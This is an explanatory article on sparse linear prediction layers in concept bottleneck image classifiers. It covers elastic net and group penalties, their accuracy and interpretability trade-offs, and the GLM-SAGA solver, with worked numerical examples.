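# Sparse linear prediction layers on concept scores and their accuracy cost

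## Concept scores, class weights and what is counted as sparse

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. It first scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as "yellow head" or "pointed bill", and then predicts the class from a weighted sum of those scores. The weights show which concepts count for or against each class, so a person can check the reasons for a prediction. But a sum over thousands of concepts is too long to check. The usual remedy is to fit the weights so that most of them are exactly zero, which leaves each class with a short list of concepts. This lowers accuracy very little on some datasets and by several percentage points on others.

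Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They required the prediction to depend on the image only through the concept scores. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can then overwrite that score and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### From image to class score

A pretrained network, the backbone, first turns the image into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a common backbone, produces 2,048 unnamed features. A concept layer then converts the features into concept scores, one per named concept.

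Koh and colleagues trained their concept layer on human annotations, which for birds meant 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Annotation is expensive, and much later work uses CLIP instead. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image and a fitting caption have similar vectors. The similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "a yellow head" is therefore a rough measure of whether the phrase fits the image.

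Some models use that similarity directly as the concept score. In *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026), the score is the dot product of the two vectors. Others train a concept layer on top of a different backbone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gets its concepts by asking the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class. It then trains a linear concept layer so that each score rises and falls across the training images with CLIP's similarity for that concept. The method is called "label-free" because nobody labels concepts by hand. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) trains its concept layer on labels from an object detector, which has to locate a concept in the image before it counts as present.

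Most of these models then standardize the scores. For each concept, they subtract the average score over the training images and divide by the standard deviation, so a score of +2 means two standard deviations above the average. Without this step, a concept whose raw scores barely vary would need a very large weight to have much effect, and the weights of different concepts would not be directly comparable.

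Last comes the final layer, with one weight for every pair of concept and class:

class score = bias + sum over all concepts of (standardized score × weight)

A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class. Because the layer is linear, these contributions and the bias, a constant for each class, add up exactly to the class score. The model predicts the class with the highest score. This exact breakdown covers only the last step. The score for "yellow head" may still not track yellow heads, since concept scores can carry class information that their names don't cover (researchers call this information leakage).

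### Four concepts and two birds

This example uses a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on the shoulder, and a model with four concepts and two classes. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Raw score | Training average | Standard deviation | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow head | 0.180 | 0.210 | 0.020 | −1.5 |
| red shoulder patch | 0.270 | 0.210 | 0.030 | +2.0 |
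| black body | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.030 | +1.0 |
| pointed bill | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.010 | +0.5 |

The next table gives the weight and then the contribution for a dense layer (no zero weights) and a sparse one. All biases are zero.

| Concept | Dense, Red-winged | Dense, Yellow-headed | Sparse, Red-winged | Sparse, Yellow-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow head | −0.6 → +0.90 | +0.9 → −1.35 | −0.5 → +0.75 | +1.0 → −1.50 |
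| red shoulder patch | +0.8 → +1.60 | −0.5 → −1.00 | +0.9 → +1.80 | −0.4 → −0.80 |
| black body | +0.3 → +0.30 | +0.4 → +0.40 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| pointed bill | +0.2 → +0.10 | −0.1 → −0.05 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| **Class score** | **+2.90** | **−2.00** | **+2.55** | **−2.30** |

Both layers predict Red-winged Blackbird by nearly the same margin (4.90 and 4.85), but the sparse layer uses only two concepts. Its remaining weights differ slightly from the dense layer's because the fitting procedure re-estimates them without the other concepts.

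In the dense columns, "black body" contributes +0.30 to the Red-winged Blackbird's score but +0.40 to the rival's, so it reduces the Blackbird's lead by 0.10. A list of contributions to the winning class explains that class's score, but explaining why it won requires a comparison with another class.

In the "yellow head" row, the photograph's score is below average and the weight to Red-winged Blackbird is negative. Their product is +0.90, so the lack of a yellow head counts in favor of Red-winged Blackbird. Oikarinen and colleagues print this kind of negative reason as "NOT yellow head". In one of their bird examples, "a red head" is the main reason for predicting Red-headed Woodpecker, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supports the prediction.

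In a diagram of a class's weights, "NOT yellow head" marks a negative weight, but in the explanation of a single image it marks a negative standardized score, whatever the sign of the weight. The label can therefore appear next to a negative contribution in an image's explanation, as it would for the Yellow-headed Blackbird here, with −1.35. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) follows both conventions too.

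A negative standardized score means the image scored below the training average, which isn't quite the same as the concept being absent. How much a concept's absence affects the prediction depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a perfect detector outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. If 5% of training images contain the concept, standardizing turns 1 into about +4.4 and 0 into about −0.2, so absence has little effect unless the weight is large. At 50%, the two values are +1 and −1, and absence counts as much as presence.

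How often negative reasons appear varies a great deal between models. Srivastava and colleagues counted them among the five largest contributions for each bird image and found 23.10% for the label-free model and 0.56% for their own. They consider negative reasons less informative, and an example from De Santis and colleagues supports this. A variant of the Srivastava model correctly classifies a photograph of a Great Grey Shrike, but its three largest reasons, "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body" and "NOT large black spider", are also true of most other birds.

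### The datasets

Five image datasets recur in this research. The concept counts below come from Oikarinen and colleagues, and the last column is the number of classes times the number of concepts.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Label-free concepts | Weights in a dense final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small general images | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| CIFAR-100 | small general images | 100 | 824 | 82,400 |
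| CUB | bird species | 200 | 211 | 42,200 |
| Places365 | scenes | 365 | 2,202 | 803,730 |
| ImageNet | general images | 1,000 | 4,505 | 4,505,000 |

CUB is the smallest dataset, with 11,788 photographs. The two CIFAR sets have 60,000 images each, and Places365 and ImageNet each have between one and two million training images. The number of concepts grows roughly with the number of classes, because GPT-3 supplies new concepts for every class name. CUB has few concepts for its number of classes because Oikarinen and colleagues used only one of their three prompts there.

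The number of concepts varies somewhat between papers, even when the concepts are generated the same way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, lists 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100, starting from the same GPT-generated sets. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet list a second time, they got 4,380 concepts, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Why a dense layer is hard to read

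On ImageNet, a dense final layer has about 4.5 million weights, and each class score is a sum of 4,505 contributions. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) keeps a dense layer and still splits each class score exactly into signed contributions, but with a concept list as long as ImageNet's, the split has too many terms for a person to read.

Printing only the largest contributions doesn't solve the problem, because the small ones add up. If 4,495 concepts contribute 0.005 each, their total is about 22.5. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a dense version of their ImageNet model and broke down one of its predictions, a poodle with a class score of 25.29. The ten largest contributions made up almost none of that score, and the remaining 4,500 or so concepts made up the rest. For comparison, De Santis and colleagues break down a sparse model's prediction of "bridegroom". Five concepts, led by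 "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", contribute a total of 9.48, and the other 2,643 contribute 0.26.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) had already addressed this difficulty in ordinary networks, whose final layers combine unnamed features. They judged layers with millions of weights intractable to examine and replaced the final layer with a sparse one that uses 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class instead of 2,048. The label-free model uses their method, and 34,550 of its 4.5 million ImageNet weights are nonzero, or about 35 per class.

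### Three counts under one name

Papers use the word "sparsity" for at least three different counts, so a model with 35 weights per class doesn't necessarily use few concepts.

**Nonzero weights per class** is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class. Srivastava and colleagues call it the Number of Effective Concepts, or NEC. It depends only on the final layer and is the same for every image.

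**Concepts active per image** is the number of concepts that affect at least one class score for a particular image. Some models lower this number with a per-image mask that turns off most concept scores before they reach the final layer. Panousis and Marcos define sparsity as the share of concepts turned off in this way.

**Distinct concepts in the whole model** is the number of concepts that have a nonzero weight for at least one class. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method for reducing this total. On five of six datasets, it reports 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a plain linear classifier given the same candidate concepts.

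The blackbird model shows how the counts differ. The third row of the table below uses a new sparse layer in which the Red-winged Blackbird depends on "red shoulder patch" and "black body", and the Yellow-headed Blackbird on "yellow head" and "pointed bill". The last row keeps the original dense layer but adds a mask, which varies by photograph and here leaves only "red shoulder patch" on.

| Model | Nonzero weights per class | Concepts active on this photograph | Distinct concepts in the model |
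|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sparse layer, classes share their concepts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse layer, classes share nothing | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dense layer with a mask | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With the mask, the class scores are +1.60 and −1.00. The prediction is the same and the explanation is one line long, but the model is fully dense when measured by the number of weights per class.

These gaps seem minor with two classes but are very large with a thousand. If each class has five nonzero weights, the whole model can use up to five times as many concepts as there are classes. On ImageNet that is 5,000, more than the entire label-free list. De Santis and colleagues found that their own model, with five weights per class, still used 2,343 of its 2,648 concepts on ImageNet and 253 of 278 on CUB. On a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, where it could use at most 35 concepts, it used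 29 of 73.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) report that the label-free ImageNet model used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts on an average image, despite its sparse final layer. Standardized scores are almost never exactly zero, so a concept with a nonzero weight for a class affects that class's score on almost every image. Their own model, which has a per-image mask, used 21 of its 3,000 concepts.

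The count of weights per class is still useful. To understand the score for "bridegroom", a reader needs only the concepts with a weight for that class, and a list of 35 or 5 concepts is manageable. But to understand why all 999 other classes scored lower, the reader would have to go through nearly every concept in the model.

Even the direction of the sparsity scale varies between papers. Srivastava and colleagues describe their final layer as having "a high sparsity of 0.2%", meaning that 0.2% of the weights are nonzero. On the scale Panousis and Marcos use, 0.2% would mean that nearly every concept is switched on.

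## Penalties that set weights to zero: L1, elastic net and group penalties

When a final layer is trained only for accuracy, nothing pushes its weights to exactly zero. To make the layer sparse, researchers add a penalty on the size of the weights, so that a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. Several well-known concept bottleneck models use the elastic net penalty with the same mix of L1 and L2 terms.

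### The training objective

Training looks for the weights and biases that minimize

average cross-entropy + λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights ]

Cross-entropy measures how wrong the predictions are. A softmax function turns an image's class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy for that image is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is about 0.11 if the probability is 90% and about 2.30 if it is 10%.

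The penalty in brackets combines the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute weights, with the squared L2 norm, which is the sum of squared weights. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α sets the mix of its two parts. Only the L1 part remains at α = 1, which gives the lasso, and only the L2 part remains at α = 0, which gives ridge regression. The penalty does not apply to the biases.

Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced the elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They had gene data in mind, with many thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples. Concept models usually have far more images than concepts, but strong correlation among many of the inputs is a difficulty in both settings.

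The formula above follows *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010). Zou and Hastie attached α to the L2 part, so a value near 1 means almost pure ridge regression in their paper and almost pure lasso in later ones. Values of λ don't carry over between papers either. Oikarinen and colleagues print the objective with the cross-entropy summed rather than averaged over all training images, which would weaken the same λ by a factor of the number of images.

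In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) applied the elastic net to concept scores. Their method adds a concept layer and a sparse final layer to an already trained network. They leave out the ½, divide the penalty by the number of concepts times the number of classes, and set α to 0.99 in every experiment. The label-free model also uses 0.99, as do De Santis and colleagues, who took the value from Wong and colleagues.

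### Why L1 gives exact zeros and L2 doesn't

Suppose a weight is at zero, and raising it slightly would lower the cross-entropy by 0.05 per unit of weight. With λ = 0.1, a pure L1 penalty adds 0.1 per unit, however small the weight is. Raising the weight would therefore increase the total loss, so it stays at zero.

A pure L2 penalty grows at a rate of 0.1 times the current weight, which is 0.001 at a weight of 0.01 and zero at a weight of zero. The weight therefore moves away from zero until the penalty grows as fast as the fit improves. L2 makes weights small, but it keeps practically every concept in the model.

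With the elastic net, a concept gets a nonzero weight for a class only if its benefit at zero is greater than λα. Solvers apply this rule through soft-thresholding, which moves a number toward zero by a fixed amount t and stops if it gets there:

- If z is greater than t, the result is z − t.
- If z is less than −t, the result is z + t.
- Otherwise the result is 0.

The solver that Wong and colleagues wrote, GLM-SAGA, alternates between two operations. It adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, and then it applies the penalty in a "proximal step". If the first operation leaves a weight at z, the proximal step turns it into

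new weight = soft-threshold(z, γλα) / (1 + γλ(1 − α))

where γ is the step size. Take γ = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0.99. The threshold is 0.1 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the divisor is 1 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 1.001. A weight of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.099) / 1.001, or about 0.201. A weight of 0.08 lies below the threshold and becomes 0.

| Weight before the step | Elastic net, α = 0.99 | L1 only, α = 1 | L2 only, α = 0 |
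|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
| −0.15 | −0.051 | −0.050 | −0.136 |

The L2 step only divides the weights, so even if the data had no further effect on the second weight, ten L2 steps would shrink it to 0.031 and no number of steps would make it zero.

λ = 1 keeps the arithmetic readable but is far too strong for a real model. When all weights are zero and the scores are standardized, raising a single weight can't lower the average cross-entropy by more than 0.5 per unit of weight, while the penalty adds 0.99, so the best solution would use no concepts. For CIFAR-100, with 170 concepts and 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a strength of 2/(170 × 100), or about 0.00012.

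### Why the scores need a common scale

The penalty depends only on the size of a weight, which depends on the units of the concept score. In the blackbird example, the raw scores had a standard deviation of 0.030 for "red shoulder patch" and 0.010 for "pointed bill". If each concept should change a class score by 0.2 per standard deviation, "red shoulder patch" needs a weight of 6.7 on the raw scores and "pointed bill" needs a weight of 20. The L1 penalty would be three times as large for "pointed bill", and the L2 penalty nine times as large, although both concepts affect the class score equally. "Pointed bill" would tend to drop out first simply because CLIP's similarities for it vary less.

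After standardization, both concepts need a weight of 0.2 and receive the same penalty. De Santis and colleagues standardize their concept scores because their solver, GLM-SAGA, assumes inputs on a common scale.

However, standardizing reduces the L1 penalty on rare concepts. Suppose the perfect detector from earlier should add 1.0 to a class score when its concept is present. If half of the training images contain the concept, the standardized weight has to be 0.5. If 5% contain it, a weight of about 0.22 is enough, so the L1 penalty is less than half as large. This may suit datasets with hundreds of classes, where a concept that singles out one class is bound to be rare.

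### Near-duplicate concepts

Concept lists from a language model tend to contain near-synonyms. Suppose "yellow head" and "head with yellow feathers" have identical scores on every image, and their weights for a class must sum to 1.0. Every way of splitting that total gives the same class scores and therefore the same cross-entropy, so only the penalty can differ between splits.

| Split of the weight | L1 part | L2 part (half the sum of squares) | Elastic net, α = 0.99 |
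|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.9950 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.9929 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.9925 |

Zou and Hastie proved that with L1 alone, shifting weight between identical inputs gives another equally good solution, while any strictly convex penalty gives identical inputs equal weights. The elastic net is strictly convex as soon as it has any L2 part. Exact copies should therefore share the weight equally even at α = 0.99, which would add two concepts to the count where one would do.

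But the even split lowers the penalty here by only 0.0025, about a quarter of a percent, and real near-duplicates are not exact copies. Zou and Hastie also derived an upper limit on the difference between the weights of two correlated inputs when both weights have the same sign. The limit is inversely proportional to the strength of the L2 part, so raising α from 0.5 to 0.99 at the same λ makes it 50 times larger. Friedman and colleagues describe an elastic net with α just below 1 as behaving much like the lasso, but without its erratic behavior under extreme correlations. The lasso tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others.

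A rough calculation, with squared error in place of cross-entropy, shows that a very small difference in correlation can remove a near-duplicate concept. Suppose two equally good concepts have scores that correlate at 0.999 with each other and at about 0.31 with the target, and λ is 0.01. At α = 0.99, one of them gets a weight of zero once its correlation with the target in the training data is about 0.0003 lower than the other's. With CUB's roughly 5,900 training images, chance alone typically produces a gap of around 0.0006, so one concept drops out more often than not, and a different sample of photographs could have removed the other one. At α = 0.5, the gap would have to reach about 0.0018, so both concepts would nearly always stay.

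The usual setting therefore keeps the lists short partly by discarding near-copies, and the choice of which to keep is unstable. A concept missing from a class's list may predict the class as well as one on it. A lower α would make the choice more stable, but at the same λ it would also leave more nonzero weights.

Some researchers remove duplicate concepts before fitting. Oikarinen and colleagues delete a concept if its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a concept already on the list, and De Santis and colleagues merge names above 0.98 under a different embedding model. These filters compare wording, so they cannot detect when two concepts' scores rise and fall together, as those for "black wings" and "black tail" may well do across bird photographs.

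### Shrinkage of the weights that survive

Soft-thresholding also shrinks the weights it keeps. With a step size of 1, the same formula gives the final weight when the loss is squared error and the concept is standardized and uncorrelated with the others. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, a weight that would be 0.30 without the penalty ends at 0.201, a third lower, while a weight of 2.00 ends at 1.90, 5% lower. Moderately useful concepts therefore look weaker relative to the strongest ones than they would without the penalty.

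The elastic net shrinks weights twice, once through the L1 penalty and once through the L2 penalty, so Zou and Hastie proposed multiplying the fitted weights by 1 plus the L2 strength. At α = 0.99 this hardly helps, because nearly all of the shrinkage comes from L1 and the factor in the example is 1.001.

A more thorough remedy is to use the penalty only to choose concepts, then refit their weights without it. Tay, Narasimhan and Hastie (2021), in *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models*, describe software for the relaxed lasso, a simplified version of this idea that can also blend the penalized and refitted weights. In classification, refitting without a penalty can make the weights grow without limit. This happens when the chosen concepts perfectly separate a class from all others in the training data, because the cross-entropy then keeps falling as the weights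 grow. It could easily happen on CUB, which has only about 30 training photographs per class. A light L2 penalty during the refit would prevent this growth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues don't refit, so the weights they display are shrunken.

An editing experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggests that the overall size of a class's weights can matter a good deal for accuracy. They trained models on photographs with a misleading companion object, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on photographs without it. Accuracy averaged 65.6% over ten such cases. It rose to 68.6% when they set the misleading concept's weight for the affected class to zero, and to 75.0% when they also scaled up the class's remaining weights to keep its total absolute weight unchanged. They attribute the gap between the two edits to an imbalance between classes,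 since deleting a large weight leaves one class with less total weight than the others. A penalty that shrinks some classes' weights more than others' could plausibly cause a milder form of the same problem.

### Removing a concept from the whole model

The L1 penalty applies to each weight separately, so a concept such as "yellow head" can have a zero weight for one bird species and a nonzero weight for another. The model drops the concept only if its weights for all classes are zero. With hundreds of classes this rarely happens, which is why the sparse ImageNet models described earlier still use most of their concepts.

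A group penalty treats all the weights of one concept as a unit:

λ × sum over concepts of √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_C²)

Here w₁ to w_C are the concept's weights for the C classes, and the square root is the L2 norm of that row of weights. Because the norm isn't squared, its gradient doesn't shrink as the weights approach zero, so the penalty can set the whole row to zero at once. This method is called the group lasso.

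The group penalty's proximal step sets a whole row of weights to zero if the row's norm is below a threshold. If the norm is above the threshold, the step multiplies every weight in the row by 1 − threshold/norm, so nonzero weights stay nonzero.

The following weights, for three concepts and three classes, are invented.

| Concept | Red-winged Blackbird | Yellow-headed Blackbird | Belted Kingfisher | Norm of the row |
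|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow head | −0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| red shoulder patch | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| pointed bill | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The L1 step below uses a threshold of 0.20. The group step uses 0.20 × √3, or about 0.35, following the custom of scaling the threshold by the square root of the group's size. Each cell gives the L1 result first, then the group result.

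| Concept | Red-winged Blackbird | Yellow-headed Blackbird | Belted Kingfisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow head | 0 / −0.06 | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0 / −0.06 |
| red shoulder patch | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0 / −0.05 | 0 / −0.05 |
| pointed bill | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.10 / 0 |

L1 leaves one weight per class, but the model still uses all three concepts. The group penalty removes "pointed bill" from every class and leaves two weights per class. The Kingfisher thereby loses the only concept whose presence was evidence for it, so only the absence of a yellow head and of a red shoulder patch can now raise its score.

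A group penalty is useful when each distinct concept takes work, for example because somebody has to check that its scores match its name. It does little to shorten the explanation of a single class, since every remaining concept normally has a weight for every class. Combining the group penalty with an L1 penalty removes some concepts entirely and leaves the others with weights for only some classes.

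The best-known sparse concept bottleneck models (the post-hoc model, the label-free model and the one by De Santis and colleagues) penalize each weight separately rather than in groups. Their training therefore limits how many concepts each class uses, but doesn't directly limit the total number used across all classes.

### LaBo's dense, normalized weights

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, select concepts before training the final layer. Their model, LaBo, starts with 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, which a second language model cuts into shorter concepts. A greedy search then picks 50 concepts for each class. It favors concepts that CLIP associates with only a few classes, and a varied selection that covers the range of the candidates.

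LaBo's final layer has no sparsity penalty. It passes the weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so none is exactly zero. (The paper's text applies the softmax across concepts, but the printed formula sums over classes. The weights are positive either way.) The softmax can put most of the weight on a few concepts, but it doesn't have to. Because no weight is negative, a concept can count against a class only by raising another class's score more.

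With 50 concepts for each of CUB's 200 classes, LaBo has 10,000 concepts and therefore two million nonzero weights. Yang and colleagues display the three concepts with the largest weights for a class, which doesn't show how much the other 9,997 contribute.

When trained on all images, LaBo averaged 85.71% accuracy over 11 datasets with concepts chosen by its search and 85.06% with concepts chosen at random. The search helped more when data were scarce. With one training image per class, accuracy was 63.03% with the search and 59.24% without it.

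Yang and colleagues also varied the number of concepts they selected per class. With all training images, average accuracy was 78.95% for one concept per class, 83.83% for five and 85.71% for fifty. Every class can also use the concepts selected for all the other classes, so it can have many more weights than the number of concepts selected for it. With five concepts per class on CUB, for example, each class's score is a sum of 1,000 contributions.

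## The GLM-SAGA solver and the regularization path

For any given λ, the elastic net objective has exactly one best set of weights, so any two solvers that fully converge produce the same sparse layer. They can still differ in speed and in whether the weights that should be zero are exactly zero when the solver stops. Speed matters for concept models because researchers usually fit about a hundred layers of different sparsity to get one they want. Exact zeros matter because researchers measure sparsity by counting nonzero weights. Wong and colleagues wrote GLM-SAGA because existing methods were either too slow or did not produce exact zeros. The label-free model and the one by De Santis and colleagues both use it to fit their final layers.

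### Why ordinary gradient descent misses zero

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train a neural network. It draws a small random group of images, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the step size.

Adding the slope of an L1 penalty to the gradient pushes each weight toward zero by a fixed amount at every step, but it rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008) explain in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* that each update adds two decimal numbers, which almost never sum to exactly 0. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, for example, the penalty moves a weight by 0.01 per step, so a useless weight of 0.004 alternates between 0.004 and −0.006 and never reaches 0.

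Rounding small weights to zero is a poor fix. Langford and colleagues point out that a weight may be small because it is useless or because it has had few updates. A proximal step (the soft-thresholding from the previous section) works better, since it sets a weight of 0.004 to 0 and keeps it there until a gradient update is large enough to move it past the threshold.

But SGD with a proximal step still has trouble setting the right weights to zero. Poon, Liang and Schönlieb (2018), in *Local Convergence Properties of SAGA/Prox-SVRG and Acceleration*, show this with a lasso problem that has three weights, three training examples and the exact solution (1, 0, 0). At that solution, the data pull the second weight away from zero with an average strength of 0.22, but the penalty holds it back with 0.33, so it should stay at zero. However, the whole pull comes from one example, which has a strength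 of 0.67 on its own. Whenever SGD draws that example, the second weight becomes nonzero. Another example does the same to the third weight, so two of the three examples move SGD off the solution. Smaller steps don't help, because the step size scales the pull and the penalty equally.

SGD also needs a step size that shrinks toward zero, which makes it slow. With a fixed step size, it keeps moving around the solution without settling on it. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a standard optimizer took about 4 hours to fit one final layer on CIFAR-10 for a single value of λ.

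### Why glmnet doesn't scale

Statisticians usually fit elastic nets with glmnet, the package by Friedman and colleagues. It uses coordinate descent, which finds the best value for one weight while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and repeats the cycle until the weights stop changing. Each update includes soft-thresholding, so some weights can become exactly zero.

Coordinate descent is slow on large layers because each update depends on the one before, so the updates have to run largely in sequence. An ImageNet layer with 2,048 features has about two million weights, and adjusting one of them involves all 1.28 million training images, so a full round takes about 2.6 trillion multiplications. Computing the gradient for the whole training set takes just as many, but a graphics processor (GPU) can do those in parallel as one large matrix product. According to Wong and colleagues,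 the best existing solvers had difficulty fitting a layer of this size for even one value of λ.

### How GLM-SAGA takes a step

GLM-SAGA builds on a method that Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014) introduced in *SAGA*. SAGA remembers the gradient that each training example had the last time it came up. When the example comes up again, SAGA doesn't simply follow the new gradient. It moves along

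new gradient − stored gradient + average of all stored gradients

The average of the stored gradients approximates the gradient over the whole training set, and the difference between the new and stored gradients corrects for changes since they were stored. The corrected direction, averaged over all possible draws, equals the true gradient.

The original method handles one example at a time, which would leave a GPU mostly idle. Gazagnadou, Gower and Salmon (2019), in *Optimal Mini-Batch and Step Sizes for SAGA*, analyzed a version with minibatches but no proximal step. They found that larger minibatches reduce total computation up to a certain size and increase it beyond that. GLM-SAGA combines minibatches with the proximal step.

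Wong and colleagues print their Algorithm 1 for linear regression. In classification, the "error" of an image for a class is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set all stored errors and the running average of the stored gradients to 0.
2. Draw a minibatch of images.
3. Compute each image's new error for every class.
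4. Multiply the new error by the image's concept scores to get its new gradient. Multiply the stored error by the same scores to recover its stored gradient.
5. Average the new gradients over the minibatch, and do the same with the stored gradients.
6. Subtract from the weights the step size times (new average − stored average + running average). Update the biases in the same way.
7. Apply the proximal step to the weights, but not to the biases.
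8. Overwrite the stored errors of these images with the new ones.
9. Add (minibatch size ÷ number of training images) × (new average − stored average) to the running average, so that it matches the table again. Then return to line 2.

The zeros in line 1 are placeholders that make the first step an ordinary SGD step. Computed gradients replace them in the table during the first pass through the data.

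The following example uses four photographs and invented numbers to follow a single weight, from "yellow head" to Yellow-headed Blackbird. GLM-SAGA computes new errors only for the minibatch, but the table lists them for all four photographs to show the true gradient.

| Photograph | Standardized score | Stored error | New error | Stored gradient | New gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Yellow-headed Blackbird | +1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
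| 2, Yellow-headed Blackbird | +1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3, another species | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4, another species | −1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | | | | **−0.300** | **−0.225** |

Suppose the minibatch consists of photographs 1 and 2. Their new gradients average −0.35 and their stored gradients −0.45, so the direction is −0.35 + 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.20. With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.500 rises to 0.520. At λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, the proximal step lowers it to 0.510. The running average becomes −0.30 + (2/4) × (−0.35 + 0.45) = −0.25, which is the average of the four stored gradients after the update.

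The true gradient is −0.225. Plain SGD would use an estimate of −0.35 for this minibatch and −0.10 for photographs 3 and 4. GLM-SAGA uses −0.20 and −0.25, so its estimate depends far less on which photographs it draws.

As the weights settle, the new and stored gradients become nearly equal and the remaining noise disappears, so the step size can stay constant. This also solves the problem with the three-weight lasso, because a single example can no longer push a weight past its threshold when the average gradient is too small. Poon and colleagues proved that SAGA reaches the exact solution's pattern of zeros after a finite number of steps and then keeps it, as long as no zero weight lies exactly at its threshold.

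### One number instead of a full gradient

A gradient has one entry per weight, so with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes it has about two million entries. At 4 bytes per entry, storing a gradient for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images would take about 10 TB.

Line 4 of the algorithm avoids this by storing only the error for each image and class, which is a single number, or about 5 GB in total for ImageNet. In a linear layer, an image's gradient for a class is that error multiplied by the image's concept scores. The scores don't change while the final layer trains, and the solver has to load them anyway, so it can recompute the gradients from the stored errors. Defazio and colleagues had already described this shortcut for linear models.

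The size of the table of errors doesn't depend on the number of concepts. With the label-free model's 4,505 concepts, a table of full gradients would grow to about 23 TB, while the table of errors would stay at 5 GB. Wong and colleagues report that the table of errors fits easily into GPU memory. For smaller GPUs, the solver has an option to keep the table on another device, according to its documentation (PyPI's *glm saga*).

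### The proximal step, with a correction

The formula for the proximal step in the paper by Wong and colleagues has a misprint. Its second condition is printed as "less than λ₁" but should be "less than −λ₁". With this correction, a weight z becomes (z + λ₁) / (1 + λ₂) only if z < −λ₁, and the formula matches the one in the previous section, where the threshold λ₁ is written as γλα and the divisor 1 + λ₂ as 1 + γλ(1 − α).

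The missing sign matters to anyone who programs the solver from the paper. With λ₁ = 0.099 and λ₂ = 0.001, a weight of 0.08 should become 0. Under the printed condition it would become (0.08 + 0.099) / 1.001, or about 0.179, so small positive weights would grow and almost no weight would be zero. The mistake appears to be confined to the paper, since the released package includes tests that compare its results with those of the machine learning library scikit-learn.

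### What the convergence theory covers

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that saving memory this way has a theoretical drawback. The gradient of the L2 penalty depends on the weights, which change at every step, so the solver can't rebuild it from an old error and the concept scores. Wong and colleagues therefore moved the L2 term out of the gradient and into the proximal step.

The proof by Gazagnadou and colleagues assumes that the part of the objective used in the gradient is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. That part must include the L2 term because cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee strong convexity, since it stays flat when weight shifts between identical concepts. Wong and colleagues conclude that the theory no longer strictly applies to their solver, but they report fast convergence in practice without much tuning.

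A closer result comes from Khaled, Sebbouh and colleagues (2020), who proved in *Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Composite Convex and Smooth Optimization* that minibatch SAGA with a proximal step converges for any smooth convex loss and convex penalty, even without strong convexity. Without it, the guaranteed convergence is slower, with the remaining gap in the objective shrinking in proportion to 1 divided by the number of steps instead of exponentially.

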